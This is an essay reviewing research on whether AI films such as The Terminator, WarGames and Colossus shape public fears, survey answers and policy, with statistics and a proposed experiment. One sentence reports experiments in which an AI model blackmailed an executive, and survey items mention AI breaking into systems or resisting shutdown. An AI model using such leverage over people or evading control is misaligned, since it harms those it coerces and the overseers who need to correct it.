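Most adults have probably seen such a film. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The paper's own survey questioned 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, and 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, almost as many as from television reports (42%) or social media (45%).

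Only 13% had learned about AI from using it themselves, but that figure is surely out of date. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied 815 Americans with no background in computer science and found that 89% had used a chatbot, so people can now compare the films with their own experience of AI.

People can watch a film without believing it. One American told Kelley and colleagues that science fiction about AI "ALWAYS ends badly", and had evidently drawn a lesson from it. But most people who said AI worried them gave no sign of where the worry came from.

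In 2019 Stephen Cave and colleagues published a survey that described eight common stories about AI to British adults, four of them hopeful and four frightening. Six of the eight caused more concern than excitement, including at least two of the hopeful ones. The survey doesn't show whether films taught people to react this way.

A 2022 study of Americans by Karim Nader and colleagues found that people who thought films and television depict AI realistically were more likely to imagine it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or spies on people. This fits the critics' complaint more closely, since it is what we would expect if films mislead people about which risks are realistic. But someone who already expects a robot apocalypse also has a reason to call a film about one realistic.

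Other surveys link science fiction to enthusiasm. Paul Brewer and colleagues reported in 2022 that Americans who watched more of it tended to be more supportive of AI. In a survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, frequent viewers were also more supportive of uploading human minds to computers, although science fiction often shows this going wrong.

These results don't fit LeCun's claim very well, but they don't refute it either, because people choose what to watch. Someone who loves technology may watch a lot of science fiction and also support AI, without the first having any effect on the second. Suppose that 100 technology enthusiasts and 100 other people have the following habits, and that films change nobody's mind:

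| | Watch science fiction | Of these, support AI | Don't watch it | Of these, support AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 60 | 48 | 40 | 32 |
| Others | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 |
| Everyone | 80 | 56 (70%) | 120 | 64 (53%) |

In this invented example, 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of the others support AI, whether or not they watch the films. Viewers are still 17 percentage points more supportive than non-viewers, because more of them are enthusiasts. Even if the films made every viewer slightly more afraid of AI, viewers would still be more supportive in the survey. Researchers can adjust for age, education and other differences, but only for those they measured.

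### Reminding people of killer robots

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a film or is reminded of one. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published such an experiment in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a political-science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. Some read the term "killer robots" instead. Before giving their views, half the sample went through a list of science-fiction films and series and said which they had seen. The other half did this afterwards.

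Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Opposition was stronger when the list of films came first, but only among the keenest fans.

The fans' greater opposition might come from whatever drew them to science fiction. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to receive it. Even so, researchers who test enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance.

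For everyone else, the experiment counts against the idea that campaigners scare the public by talking about killer robots. It is a weaker test of LeCun's claim, which was about the effect of the films themselves, because a list of titles can only revive old memories. Someone frightened by *The Terminator* in 1984 would already have that fear when taking the survey, wherever the list appeared.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about six percentage points.

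Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views, and few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons against letting machines decide to kill. Someone could have these reasons without ever having seen a film, though people don't always know where their fears come from.

An earlier survey by Carpenter had a similar result. Support for a ban was the same whether the question mentioned the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

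### Showing people the story

A more direct test is to show people a whole film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films, neither of which they had seen or heard of. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

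Students who had seen the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of what service robots could do for elderly people. The difference was 1.00 points on a five-point scale, and 0.97 two weeks later. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use such a robot, which was not a significant difference. With so few students, the true effect on willingness could plausibly have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

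So one film can leave a lasting impression of what a machine is for. If *The Terminator* works in the same way, its audience may come away with a clear but possibly wrong idea of what a military AI does. However, *Robot and Frank* is a gentle film about a helpful machine, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about the dangers of human hubris might have had a more negative effect. The students also judged only how clear their own idea was, and nobody checked whether it was correct.

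Appel and colleagues describe several other experiments in which people read stories containing true and false statements about the world, then used both to answer general-knowledge questions. In 2014 David Rapp and colleagues found that readers relied on such statements less when the story was set in a fantastic world than in an ordinary one. People may therefore be more guarded when watching a film about a robot from the future than when watching *WarGames*, which takes place in an ordinary suburb and a real military headquarters.

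The strongest experimental evidence that a dark story can change a serious opinion has nothing to do with AI. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with 272 American adults and about 700 students. Some of them read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes children fight to the death, and watched scenes from the film. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how justified various actions would be against an unjust government. The table compares them with people who read and watched nothing:

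| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | No story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 | −1 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 | 6 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 | 7 |

These are averages across the three experiments. In the third experiment alone, the differences for violent protest and armed rebellion were about five points, too small to rule out chance.

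Jones and Paris also tested whether violence on screen alone could cause the change. According to their summary in Good Authority, car chases and fights from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect. News reports and footage of real protesters facing tear gas in Thailand had little effect either. The story itself seems to have mattered, and it moved people more than real events did. It did not make them trust politicians less, although people often accuse dark fiction of this.

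The effect was modest, since even after *The Hunger Games* the average person rated armed rebellion well below the middle of the scale. It was an effect on moral judgement, and the experiments did not measure whether people thought such a government was likely to arise. Someone could likewise leave *Terminator 2* with more sympathy for people who blow up a laboratory without thinking Skynet any more likely.

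A story might also work by making a remote danger feel personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write about how a policy failure would affect their own lives, while an AI system suggested details based on their circumstances. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding that delayed a medical appointment, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read a ready-made story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

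| Subject | Compared with | Risk felt closer by | Support for action rose by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | A ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | A ready-made story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A rise of 0.54 would put an average person above about 70% of the comparison group, and a rise of 0.16 above about 56%.

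Writing about their own lives made both risks feel closer to participants by almost the same amount, but it clearly changed their policy views only for satellites. A film could therefore make an AI catastrophe feel vivid without changing what its audience wants a government to do. Films also lack the personal detail that produced these effects, since everyone who watches *Terminator 2* sees the same Skynet, much as everyone in the comparison group read the same story.

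### Warnings without a film

If people's fears came only from fiction, factual warnings would not add much to them. Hou and colleagues have some evidence on this from a study mainly about the effect of describing AI in human terms. Most of their 815 participants read neutral articles about AI that either did or did not describe it this way, and the wording made little difference. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI. One reported the warnings the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave when he left Google, and another described experiments in which an AI model blackmailed an executive.

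These 97 people's views of AI's effect on society became less positive by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit two hypotheses, here that views changed or that they didn't. The results fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change for the effect on society, and about 37 times better for safety testing.

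Loss of control is closer to the subject of the films, but the result for it was inconclusive. Average agreement that people might lose control of AI fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, although one would expect a rise. The Bayes factor was 0.68, which favours neither hypothesis.

Agreement may have fallen because the questions changed. People considered fairly mild statements before reading, such as that AI can influence opinions, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell further, by about 0.35 points, among people who answered the same questions but read neutral articles about language models. So the warnings may have increased concern about control, by perhaps 0.2 points. But this is a guess from the averages, because Hou and colleagues compared the 97 people only with their own earlier answers.

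A live argument seems to move people too. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a short talk at Harvard and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Of about 180 audience members, 89 answered a survey both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 51% to 57%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, though 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

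The audience was not typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and before Soares spoke they were already far more worried than the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, whose average was 16%. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt obliged to give a higher number after the talk. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk about his book.

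Of the 15 people in the audience who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects among people who knew less about the subject. If films work in the same way, a person's first film about AI might affect their beliefs much more than later ones, and studies of adults would mostly measure the effect of the later ones.

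Critics also worry that stories of extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more whichever headlines they saw. Films are much longer than headlines and may affect people differently, and a legislature has limited time to act even if the public is concerned about both. Still, the result weakens the argument that fear of Skynet distracts the public from AI's present harms.

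### A president and a campaign

Averages across thousands of people can miss a film's effect on one powerful viewer. President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend after it opened. A few days later, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

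In September 1984, after more than a year of official studies, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The directive gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting them, including many outside the military. Congress thought this gave the agency too much power over civilian systems and reduced that role in 1987.

The film prompted Reagan to ask a question, and people who could answer it then checked, so the film did not have to persuade him that its story was realistic. Willis Ware, the expert who advised the film's writers, had been warning about remote access to computers since 1967, so the information was available long before Reagan asked for it. The directive might have come eventually without the film.

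The directive that followed Reagan's question addressed only one of the film's two dangers, intruders like its teenage hacker. It left out the decision to replace the missile crews, which is the part critics find hard to believe. A viewer who took *WarGames* as a warning about computer break-ins would have learned something true, whether or not they found the generals' decision believable.

One famous case can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the films that presidents watched without being influenced. But the case may not be unique. In Good Authority, Jones and Paris mention research by J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave, who found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers influenced foreign policy under Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush.

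The best evidence that films can hold back a real warning comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. She had also followed the issue's early years for a book on how campaigners choose causes. In Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*, she writes that journalists were comparing such weapons to *The Terminator* as early as 2007. When a group of concerned scientists asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations turned them down because they worried that the hype would make people see the issue as "science fiction". They did not start their campaign until 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

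Here the films seem to have made a warning harder to give, because the campaigners expected ridicule and held back. The surveys suggest that they were too pessimistic. When researchers asked Americans about autonomous weapons, most of those who gave reasons for their fears took the matter seriously, and even the phrase "killer robots" did not put people off a ban. The hype may not explain the whole delay, since an organisation can have other reasons to put off campaigning against weapons that barely exist.

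### An experiment that would test the complaint

None of these studies tested whether a film changes beliefs about how an AI would gain control. Hou and colleagues came closest, but they used factual articles and asked whether people could override an AI or turn it off. Someone who agrees that we might be unable to turn it off could be imagining a reckless general, years of gradual reliance or a break-in. The critics complain that films make people imagine the wrong scenario.

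Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to watch *Colossus*, where a president hands over the missiles in a day, *The Final Reckoning*, where the AI breaks in, or a film with no AI in it. They would ask the same questions before the film and a few weeks afterwards:

- How likely is it that a government will deliberately give an AI control of its weapons?
- How likely is it that people will come to depend on AI step by step until they can't take back control?
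- How likely is it that an AI will break into systems that nobody gave it?

If the critics are right, people who watched *Colossus* would give a higher answer to the first question but not to the others. If films make the whole subject seem ridiculous, all three answers would fall. To test whether a film makes people more likely to dismiss a true warning, the researchers could then show everyone a factual report of a real break-in and ask how seriously they took it.

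The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who think something likely. Appel and colleagues had fewer than 30. The researchers would also need people who had not already seen the films, which is easier with *Colossus* than with *The Terminator*. And the experiment would measure the effect of one evening's viewing, whereas many adults have been hearing jokes about Skynet for decades.
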